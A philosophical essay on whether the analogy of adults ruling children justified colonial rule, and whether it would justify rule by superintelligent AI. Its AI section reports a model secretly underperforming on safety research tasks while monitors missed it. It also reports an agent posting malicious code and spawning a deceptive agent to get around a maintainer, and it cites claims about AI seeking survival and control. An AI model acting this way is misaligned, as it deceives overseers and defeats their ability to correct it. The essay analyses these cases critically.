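Suppose the governor consults the best lawyers in Europe and issues a constitution that settles who may vote, who owns the land, which religions the state will support and what language the courts will use. He may know better than the inhabitants how to stop ministers from bullying judges. But what the inhabitants have reason to do about land and religion depends a good deal on what they believe and care about, which they know better than he does.

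Raz's independence condition is an even bigger obstacle. People reasonably prefer to choose their own husbands and wives even if a matchmaker would choose better, because part of a marriage's value comes from the couple having chosen it. The same is arguably true of the basic terms on which members of a society live together. A defender of colonial rule could reply that constitutions affect other people too, so mistakes are not a private matter. But that is a good reason to give everyone affected a say, rather than to let a governor decide for them.

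Viehoff's conditions also raise a problem for the claim that superior knowledge gives a right to rule. People can judge a doctor by counting how many patients die, but to judge whether someone is wise about justice they have to use their own ideas of justice. A Hindu landlord and his Muslim tenant will probably admire different people. So in a country with many moral outlooks, most inhabitants are unlikely to have reason to obey the same moral expert.

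Colonial subjects might obey the governor because he represents the Crown, without asking whether he is wise. Viehoff compares this with a child who obeys his mother because she is his mother, and benefits without understanding why. But a mother can teach her son when to stop obeying her, and the state can step in if she mistreats him. In politics there is usually no outsider who can step in. Power also attracts people who want its rewards but lack wisdom, and subjects who never asked whether their ruler was wise won't notice when such people take over.

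A defender might reply that people need some constitution, and that even an imperfect one may be better than years of argument. That can be a reason to obey, but it comes from the need for common rules, not from the governor's learning, so it would equally support rules made by a local assembly. The inhabitants would still have a reason to elect knowledgeable people to the assembly, as Viehoff accepts.

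In 1927 Britain appointed seven British members of Parliament, and no Indians, to review the Indian constitution. The Indian National Congress and many others boycotted them, and in 1928 a committee under the lawyer Motilal Nehru produced an Indian draft. In 1935 Parliament passed a long new constitution for India. After independence, India's Constituent Assembly copied many of its provisions and added a list of fundamental rights and votes for all adults. The British drafters evidently had some useful knowledge, and Indians used it without leaving the British in charge.

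### The doctor and the competent patient

Arguments for expert rule often use the doctor and the parent together as examples, but the two work differently. If a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious, a newly qualified doctor may treat her without asking. If she is awake and understands her situation, even the most eminent surgeon in the country may not operate without her permission. The surgeon knows far more than the junior doctor but has less right to proceed, because that right depends on the patient's condition and not on how much more the doctor knows than she does.

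Once something else has shown that a person needs a guardian, knowledge helps decide who the guardian should be, because a court should not appoint an incompetent one. Mill used knowledge this way in his case for foreign despots.

If superior knowledge were enough to give a country the right to rule others, then whenever another country became more knowledgeable, the right would pass to it. In 1900 German universities led the world in chemistry and much of medicine, but nobody in London proposed that Germany should govern Britain.

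## Whether kind and competent tutelage would still be wrong

Bain's objection to even the best trustee is hard to test on real empires, because most profited from their colonies and few tried to leave quickly. A thought experiment can remove those faults.

Suppose a million people live on an island and govern themselves tolerably well. The adults are as competent as adults anywhere, but the hospitals are bad and one child in ten dies before the age of five. A rich country offers to govern the island for twenty years, and most of the islanders say no. The rich country takes over anyway, with so much force that nobody fights. It spends all the taxes it collects on the island, adds money of its own and publishes its accounts. It also bans a strong local liquor that was ruining people's livers. Child deaths fall to one in fifty. After exactly twenty years, the country hands back the government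 and leaves.

Premise 4 is true of this ruler, but premise 2 is false of the islanders. Estlund would still ask what gives the rich country the right to rule. The country's defenders might then drop any claim to such a right and ask what the islanders have to complain about.

### Treating adults as minors

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant imagined a government that cares for its people as a father cares for his children. Its subjects have to rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because it leaves them with no rights, so anything they enjoy is a favour from the ruler.

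Kant thought government exists to protect people's freedom to choose and pursue their own ends, as far as this leaves others equally free (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, he denied that the citizens' happiness is a proper end of the state. Banning liquor for the drinkers' own good would therefore be despotic, even if it added ten years to their lives.

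The rich country could answer Kant by repealing the ban. It could then run honest courts, clean the water and open hospitals that nobody has to use, leaving each islander to be happy in his own way. That government would no longer be paternal in Kant's sense, but the islanders would still have no say in it. Kant's argument is therefore a clearer objection to the ban than to the takeover.

In an essay published in 2000, the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly hers to control, because they think theirs is better. A competent adult can resent this as an insult even if it does her good. How to govern the island was the islanders' business, so the takeover insulted them too.

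On this account, much depends on the ruler's motive. Shiffrin was defending courts against the charge that they are paternalistic when they refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A judge may simply not want to help one person exploit another, without supposing that the victim can't look after herself. Similarly, the rich country might have taken over to stop an epidemic from reaching its own ports, with no opinion about the islanders' judgment. The islanders would have lost just as much control over their government, but it is harder to say that anyone insulted them.

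Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, similarly argue that the fundamental wrong of real empires was to regard colonized people as minors or mentally incompetent adults, and that this belief made it easier to exploit and humiliate them. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that some conquests began without this belief. Japan colonized Korea partly to protect itself by controlling the surrounding area. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had hit the French consul, which would hardly have been an affront if the French had thought him childlike. Weltman's other example, James I's charter for Virginia, is weaker. The charter let the colonists mint coins for trade with the inhabitants, which shows that James thought the inhabitants able to bargain, but he could have thought so and still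 considered them unfit to govern themselves. Still, Weltman seems right that a conqueror can rob and humiliate people without thinking of them as children.

### Power that nobody can check

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that domination makes people unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them, so his answer doesn't depend on what the ruler thinks. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but only because the master chooses not to whip him, so the slave has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. The islanders were in a similar position for twenty years, because they could not have stopped the rich country if it had closed their newspapers or decided to stay.

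In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Valentini describes a slave who agreed to his position and whose master is entirely benevolent. Many people still find the relationship objectionable. If they are right, the islanders would have had some complaint even if they had voted for the takeover, as long as they could not later reverse that decision.

One objection is that if an unchecked ability to interfere is enough to make people unfree, nobody is free, because in any democracy enough citizens could band together and strip a neighbour of her rights. Pettit can reply that a crowd that might one day organize is different from a government that already has an army on the island.

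A more practical objection is that the rich country could give up some of its power, for instance to an independent court. This would greatly reduce the domination without ending foreign rule, although Pettit would presumably want the islanders to share control of the government.

### Equal and reciprocal terms

Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) argues that colonialism denies people "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation", first in how the political association begins and often also in how it works afterwards. The rich country denied the islanders such terms in both ways. Even if it had given them seats in its parliament from the first day, it would still have denied them equal terms in how the association began.

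Ypi compares this with forced marriage. Suppose parents make their daughter marry a drunken bully, regret it, end the marriage and force her to marry a richer and more considerate man. The second husband is better, but she had no say in choosing either.

Most people have never consented to their own government either, so Ypi needs to explain why ordinary states are different. She likens their citizens to children in a family, whose lack of consent is less troubling because they will one day take responsibility for the household. She compares a colonized people, usually cast as the children in such arguments, to a bride whose parents never asked for her consent.

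She takes her standard partly from Kant, who held that Europeans needed a contract to settle on land that herding or hunting peoples depended on, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 shows how a contract can fail this test. In the English text, Maori chiefs gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to Queen Victoria. In the Maori text, they gave up the government of their land but kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which sounds much like sovereignty.

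Valentini objects that Ypi does not make clear whose consent is missing. If each individual's consent is required, the theory condemns far too much, including the present governments of Spain and the Netherlands and any policeman who stops a violent man without his consent. If the group's consent is required, then a foreign power would wrong a tyrannical state by taking it over against its will, even if the tyrant's subjects welcomed the takeover. Valentini finds this implausible because she thinks groups matter only for what they do for their members.

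Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, and Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, both think this is a false choice. Renzo's example is a couple deciding how to bring up their children. A stranger who forces a decision on them wrongs both parents, even the one who preferred it, because each wanted to decide with the other. Likewise, an islander who had always wanted better hospitals could still object that the rich country took the decision away from her and her neighbours.

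### The Crimea test

Renzo rejects Ypi's account for a different reason. If colonialism is wrong because it forces people into a political association against their will, it is wrong in the same way as Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. He thinks these are different wrongs, and that a theory of colonialism should distinguish between them.

His own theory rests on two conditions that a people must meet to determine its own future:

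1. **Agency:** its members cooperate through common institutions, so that the people can make decisions and act on them.
2. **Authorship:** the decisions come from its members and not from outsiders.

In Renzo's view, annexation destroys the first condition. The people of Crimea stopped taking part in Ukraine's decisions and could take part in politics only as members of Russia. He compares this to putting someone in a permanent coma. He compares colonial rule to hypnosis, because it leaves the first condition in place but removes the second. The islanders still have their own laws, taxes and officials, but another country decides what those laws are.

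Renzo adds the condition that the colonizer controls the people through legal authority. A country that secretly bribes the island's president also undermines the islanders' decisions, but they can demand that it stop. Under colonial rule they have no legal right to complain and cannot sign their own treaties. If a foreign power threatens them with an embargo, they may give in, but the choice is still theirs.

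The theory also covers milder forms of colonial rule. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, set up local authorities under traditional leaders so that Africans could begin to take part in government. Renzo thinks this arrangement would have wronged Africans even if it had worked as Cameron hoped, because the British still had a large share in the decisions.

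The Crimea test is less decisive than Renzo suggests. It shows that Ypi's theory does not distinguish annexation from colonialism, but she regards both as wrong for the same reason and may see no need to distinguish them. Renzo also relied on the fact that commentators did not call the annexation colonial, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many writers have described Russian rule there as colonial.

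French Algeria is a second test. Nearly everyone calls French rule there colonial, even though France declared Algeria French territory in 1848, which sounds like annexation. Renzo can explain this, because France kept most Algerians as a separate and subordinate people instead of absorbing them as equal citizens.

Renzo accepts that citizens who have no commitment to deciding things with their compatriots do not suffer this particular wrong, so an islander who never cared about politics could not complain of it. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, also argues that a right of self-determination strong enough to rule out all colonialism would let a rich region secede to avoid paying taxes for poorer ones. Renzo could reply that he asks others to respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just, but then an unjust people loses some of its protection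 against foreign rule.

### If only results matter

Weltman concludes that colonialism is wrong only because of what it does to people. This view, which he calls *cosmopolitan instrumentalism*, starts from the idea that everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, so borders have no moral importance of their own. He thinks every actual colonial project has been unjust by this standard, for reasons including massacres, slavery, famine and lasting inequality. But he would not object in principle if Canada annexed the United States without bloodshed and brought it universal health care. He would presumably say the same about the island.

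Critics of empire have often based their case on its results. In its 1930 declaration of complete independence, the Indian National Congress accused Britain of ruining India economically, politically, culturally and spiritually. Congress also complained of lost freedom, but Weltman is right that most of its charges concerned particular harms.

Moore (2016) classes Valentini among those who think colonialism was only contingently unjust. Valentini asks readers to imagine that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it justly and gives Canadians an equal vote. Most people feel this is wrong, but she suggests that the feeling may be mistaken. Real takeovers are usually violent and driven by greed, so people have sensibly learned to condemn them all, and they do so even in an imagined case without violence or greed.

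That could be true, but the same explanation would apply to a kind slave-owner. Real slavery was brutal too, and hardly anyone concludes that owning a person is acceptable if the owner is kind enough. Moore, whom Weltman quotes, thinks the injustice of colonial rule is as firm a starting point for moral theory as the injustice of slavery.

Valentini also considers an idea from the political philosopher Anna Stilz, that people may have an interest in living under institutions they can see as their own creation. If so, the takeover of the island harmed the islanders after all, and an instrumentalist should weigh that harm against the children's lives. The disagreement would then be partly about how serious the harm is. For example, a people might reasonably accept foreign rule to stop a famine but not to get better roads.

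The instrumentalist has a strong empirical case against tutelage. Nobody could have known at the start that the rich country would keep its promises, and a selfish country would have made the same ones. Suppose a sincere ruler does 10 units of good and an insincere one does 90 units of harm. Allowing every country that promises kindness to rule will then do more good than harm only if more than nine in ten of them are sincere. The record of empire gives no reason to expect a share close to that.

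### If the islanders were not competent

Now suppose that an illness has left nearly every adult on the island with severe dementia. Kant's and Shiffrin's objections to the rich country mostly no longer apply, because giving a guardian's care to someone who can't judge what is good for her neither insults nor misrepresents her. These objections depend on premise 2 being false, so they can't help to show that it is false.

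Pettit's objection survives as a demand for outside supervision, since people with dementia suffer from unchecked power at least as much as anyone else.

Ypi's theory applies only to people who can deliberate about terms, so it no longer rules out the takeover. But if some islanders recovered, or their children grew up, the rich country would have to let them take charge. Renzo's theory also requires some competence, though not much. A people that can obey common laws, pay taxes and cooperate with officials has the agency he describes, even if it governs itself badly. His theory would exclude only a people that could not maintain any common institutions. Stilz allows outsiders to govern temporarily where a people cannot yet establish a decent government of its own, and only to prepare it to do so. That would not permit outsiders to rule the original islanders, who already had a decent government.

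An instrumentalist thinks competence matters only because it affects the results. If foreign rule would make people's lives better overall, it could be permissible even over capable adults. For example, Canada could be permitted to take over the United States if Americans would be better off overall, whether or not they were immature. An instrumentalist who defends kind tutelage therefore doesn't need the comparison with children.

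## Whether a gap between humans and AI revives the argument

The people on the imagined island needed a guardian only because an illness had left nearly every adult with dementia. Some computer scientists expect AI systems to become so capable that every healthy adult will seem like a small child compared with them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known person to make this comparison.

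### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems should have "maternal instincts" towards people. His reasoning, which Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports, runs roughly like this:

1. Any clever AI system that pursues goals will soon acquire two more, staying alive and getting more control.
2. People will therefore fail if they try to dominate a *superintelligent* system, meaning one far more capable than any human.
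3. The only case Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. Developers should therefore build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

Such a system might rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton replies that most human mothers would never choose to switch theirs off, even if that made life easier. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports that he also hopes maternal systems would protect people from systems that don't care about them.

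Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026, complaining that almost nobody was working on the problem (Fabbretti, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*), and again the next month, when he compared people supervising a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Defenders of empire compared colonized peoples with children to justify taking power over them. Hinton expects AI systems to gain power whether or not they have any right to it, and he asks how people could survive that. But someone could easily turn his comparison into an argument for accepting rule by AI.

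His third step also stretches the word "control". A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. If people had only a baby's control over AI, the AI might look after them very well and still leave them no part in governing themselves. Hinton could rightly reply that this is better than extinction. That is a reason to put up with a guardian, but it doesn't give the guardian a right to rule.

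Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". But a court can take a child away from a mother who mistreats it, and a grown child can leave home. People ruled by a superintelligent system might have neither protection.

Boran objects that the proposal treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She would prefer governance and accountability. Her objection about gender counts against Hinton's wording more than his plan, since he could speak of a devoted father instead. Her point about accountability is more serious, because his plan provides none.

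Boran also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This objection would matter less if people could supervise the system, because supervision can also restrain a guardian. But Hinton wants AI to have a maternal instinct because he doubts that anyone could supervise it.

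Two other leading AI researchers would keep people in charge. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Zhao (2025) that AI is a tool and that people must always steer it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to hard-wire guardrails into AI systems, including empathy and "subservience to humans", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, but a subservient system is closer to the assistant that Hinton rejected. The three disagree mainly about whether people could keep a much more capable system subservient, which nobody has yet been able to test.

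### A small experiment in raising a machine

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. Balogh proves that a program whose goal ignores what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes its designers label as harmful, so somebody has to supply the care from outside.

In Balogh's simulated world, a few people sometimes get thirsty, and the "child" network has two steps to bring them water, but it earns a reward for doing its own task instead. If the water is poisoned, the child has to swap it first. A "mother" network stops harmful choices and trains the child to make the same judgments. Once the mother is gone, a veto built into the child still blocks any action it has learned to rate as unacceptable, however large the reward. In tests on this world and a second one about speech,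 the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The result is interesting, but it is a long way from what Hinton needs. Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance, and the main world has only 27 kinds of situation. He did not test a child that was more capable than its mother. He also has no general proof that the child would keep the veto if it could remove it, which is what Hinton's comparison with human mothers is meant to assure us of.

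### An uneven gap

Hinton was talking about future systems. The gap between people and the AI systems of late 2026 is already large in some subjects, but very uneven.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), together with a version that a computer can check line by line. A LessWrong writer, djbinder, found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that 32 of the hundred most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, a period when AI produced many results.

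Yet in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) could still put together 544 questions that are easy for people but that the best models sometimes get wrong. On a single try, the top five models each answered at least 96% correctly. When the researchers repeated each question with slight variations and counted only consistent success, the average fell to 86%. Most mistakes were about what was in a picture. The test shows that models' failures are hard to predict, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

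An adult is better than a four-year-old at nearly everything that matters for looking after a four-year-old. Today's AI systems don't have that kind of advantage over adults. They are more like a brilliant specialist who occasionally makes simple mistakes, and people don't usually choose such a specialist as their guardian. To consider the argument in its strongest form, the rest of this section supposes that a future system surpasses everyone at everything.

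### The premises with a superintelligent guardian

A gap between humans and AI would not affect premise 1, that adults may rule children for the children's own good. It would seem at first to strengthen premise 2, that the people in question lack the capacities for self-government as children do. Banerjea and Dutt could pass their rulers' examination, but no human could outscore a superintelligent system. The gap would hold for every person and not just on average, so the objection that abilities vary within a group would no longer apply.

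But whether an adult needs a guardian depends on whether she has enough ability to run her own affairs, not on how far an AI system surpasses her. Suppose that running one's own affairs takes 50 units of ability, an ordinary adult has 80 and the best AI system has 90. If next year's system has 9,000, the adult still has 80 and still needs only 50. She can choose a job, bring up her children and vote as well as she could the year before.

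A defender of AI rule could reply that the threshold will rise. If AI systems write contracts that no one can understand and run markets that change too fast for anyone to follow, the adult may need 200 units to manage her savings. This is possible, but a conqueror who replaces a country's laws raises the threshold in the same way. She could reasonably ask for contracts she can read, or an AI adviser she can dismiss, before anyone appoints a guardian for her.

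A more worrying possibility is manipulation. Boran recounts Hinton's suggestion that a superintelligent system could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets. If so, adults really would be unable to protect their interests when dealing with it. But a swindler's ability to fool anybody does not entitle him to be his victims' guardian. Their weakness is a reason to restrain him or to have someone else protect them.

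Premise 3 fits this case poorly. A child catches up with her parents, and defenders of empire at least promised that colonized peoples would catch up with Europe. People would not grow into superintelligent systems. AI tutors might teach them a great deal, but if independence required equality with the AI, they would probably never qualify. The nearest comparison is therefore Locke's lifelong ward, except that ordinary adults have enough reason to govern themselves. Without a threshold for independence or an end to the guardianship, the argument rests on Sepúlveda's principle that the more perfect should rule the less perfect.

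### Who builds the guardian

Premise 4, that the guardian will use its position for the ward's good, now involves two parties, the AI system and the company that makes it. The company's interests are easier to identify. Hinton told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that short-term profits drive research for the owners of AI companies. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, notes that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure before it had made a net profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has openly warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but a company with such large spending commitments has strong reasons to want people to rely on its product. The English rule that barred a child's possible heirs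 from guardianship would also exclude an AI company.

The system itself might not be loyal to people even if its makers were. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as research into making AI more capable, but about 10% in matched tasks framed as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

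OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts that the model expressed, and thought an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks. The model may therefore have had something like good motives. That makes the result more relevant to guardianship, because guardians have to account for what they do. Even a well-meaning guardian takes a decision away from the people she answers to when she secretly neglects instructions she disagrees with.

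Field reports a cruder case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a November 2026 lecture. During a safety evaluation, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

Neither case shows that a future system must be disloyal. An AI system has one advantage over a colonial governor, because its makers can test it thousands of times before giving it any power and retrain it if it fails. This advantage shrinks if the system can tell when it is being tested. Fabbretti cites the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, which warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behaviour.

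Good motives would not remove the danger of domination either. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Hinton expected even a very benevolent superintelligent system to take control away from people much of the time, "because that's the way to get stuff done". If it did, Mill's objection to the all-seeing despot would apply to the whole world.

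A larger gap strengthens premise 5 the least. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies equally to an expert who is slightly cleverer than other people and to one who is a million times cleverer. A superintelligent system might know enough to answer Dahl's doubts about guardians' knowledge, but it would still need some right to decide how much risk other people should run.

Someone might argue instead that a superintelligent system should take over to prevent a nuclear war that people left to themselves will start. That would be a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with children, because it would apply even to perfectly mature adults.

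### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a limited form of AI rule, in which a superintelligent system has authority over one defined matter, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. He also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if developers could make it loyal.

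He puts this proposal through six tests, each of which he treats as a necessary condition:

| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system meet a defensible standard of rightful authority, such as giving reasons that citizens can assess? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone see what it does, make it explain itself and penalize it? | Depends on technical progress |
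| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and restrain its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Would the rest of government survive if it failed? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

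Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap itself and would persist in any version of the proposal. The resilience failure arises because relying on one system creates a single point of failure, and several systems that check one another might solve it. The subsidiarity failure comes from the system's success. If it manages one problem better than any government, legislatures will sensibly hand it a second and then a third. In a crisis it may act beyond its mandate, and people will probably forgive it if the result is good. The people could end up with very little left to govern even if no single step was foolish.

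His most useful observation is that the checks on a superintelligent system can all fail together, because each depends on whether human overseers can judge what it is doing. If they can't, they will not understand its explanations, notice its mistakes or know when to dismiss it. With a central bank, one working check makes up for a weak one. If the bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else.

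Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on distinguishing hidden reasoning from reasoning nobody could follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, although its maker kept its workings secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but people might not understand a superintelligent system even if everything about it were published. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), Hinton predicted at a festival in October 2026 that people will one day fail to understand some of what AI systems tell them, just as rats fail to understand prime numbers.

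The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this is a little too pessimistic. People can be sure that a theorem is true even if they could not have found the proof and struggle to follow it, because a simple, trusted program checks each step. Rats have no such checker. But the method works because mathematicians agree on exactly what the theorem says and what counts as a proof. People have no such agreement about what makes a tax fair, so a program cannot check fairness in the same way.

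Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. He took his tests from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge their rulers, and applied them to a ruler he had defined as beyond their understanding. He first answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to fail everything. That is true, but humans run all those institutions, so it doesn't settle whether the tests suit a superintelligent one. In his second and better answer, he admits the assumption and asks whether each failure is the fault of the proposal or the theory.

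With non-domination, the fault probably lies in the proposal to give the system power. Rost says that Pettit's theory was not designed to explain what it means to contest the decisions of a vastly abler ruler. But the theory seems to clearly imply that people who cannot restrain such a ruler are not free. Theorists might find a form of restraint that works despite the difference in ability. Until they do, people's inability to restrain the system is a reason to withhold power from it.

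### The case for a narrow authority

Rost thinks Raz's account of authority as a service offers AI its most promising route to legitimacy. People already obey machines in a few matters, and their reasons fit that account well. Airliners carry a simple program that detects when two aircraft are about to collide and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, a crew followed a human controller's instruction to descend despite the program's instruction to climb. The two aircraft collided, and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the program even when a controller contradicts it.

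Both of Raz's conditions hold, because pilots avoid more collisions by obeying the program and lose nothing important by not deciding for themselves. Engineers can compare its record with what happened before airlines installed it. Its authority lasts less than a minute and covers only whether to climb or descend. Pilots who obey it are not being treated as children, any more than people who are ordered to boil their water during a cholera outbreak.

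An AI system might earn more authority in the same way. Suppose a region's officials order timely evacuations before 70% of dangerous floods, while an AI system would do so before 95%, with equally few false alarms. Residents can check this against the river's height. They could reasonably pass a law making the system's evacuation orders binding.

Fiduciary duties would provide the safeguards. The law could forbid the system's maker to profit from its orders, require a public record of every decision, let any resident challenge an order afterwards, and end the arrangement after five years unless the residents' representatives renew it. Rost finds fiduciary theory the most favorable to an AI authority, because people need not have chosen their fiduciary. He adds that they must be able to judge the fiduciary's performance and end the relationship, which a very large gap between humans and AI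 would make difficult.

Two problems remain even for flood warnings. A much more capable system could influence the figures people use to judge it, for instance by ordering evacuations so often that nobody can tell which ones were necessary. And officials who have not made an evacuation decision for twenty years may no longer be able to tell whether the system is making good ones, in which case the right to overrule it would have little practical effect. The region could reduce both risks by having a rival system audit the orders and by requiring officials to practise making the decisions themselves, although this would cost money that some people would consider wasted.

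If these safeguards worked, the system would have real but limited authority, based on its record on one task and on people's power to withdraw that authority. Neither basis requires showing that the residents are immature.

### Developers as the guardians

Some writers reverse the comparison and treat AI systems as the children. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) borrows from a writer on motherhood the idea that people can unlearn domination by refusing to dominate children. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends that developers start raising the most advanced systems as parents who encourage independence would. It predicts that such systems would deceive people less and make better decisions in situations their training did not cover. Researchers could test this prediction,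 unlike most claims about child races.

A guardian needs a ward with interests of its own, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any. Fabbretti reports that Hinton believes current systems have subjective experience and thinks it would be hypocritical to give beings more intelligent than people fewer rights than people have. LeCun and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, deny that today's systems are conscious. If they are right, these systems have no interests of their own, so their developers are not their guardians.

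If Hinton is right, the developers are in an awkward position because they sell their wards' work, decide what their wards will want, and judge for themselves when, if ever, the wards are ready for independence. Queensland's protectors could also sell Aboriginal workers' work and judge for themselves when, if ever, the workers were ready for independence, but they could not decide what the workers would want.

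In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) calls the analogy between recognizing machines and emancipating human beings "powerful but perilous". He fears that it trivializes what slaves, women and indigenous peoples achieved and ignores the difference between feeling something and simulating it. Colonized adults had always been able to run their own lives, and their rulers had plenty of evidence of this, but nobody yet has comparable evidence that an AI system has a life of its own to run.
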